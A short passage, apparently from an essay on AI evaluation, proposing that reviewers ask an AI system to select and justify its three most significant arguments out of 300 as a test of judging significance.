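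Reviewers could likewise ask an AI system that has produced 300 correct arguments to submit three and explain why it chose them. In the invented example, where 3 of the 300 matter, a random choice would include at least one of those only about 3% of the time. A system that regularly did much better would show some ability to judge significance, and reviewers would have to read only three arguments for each test.
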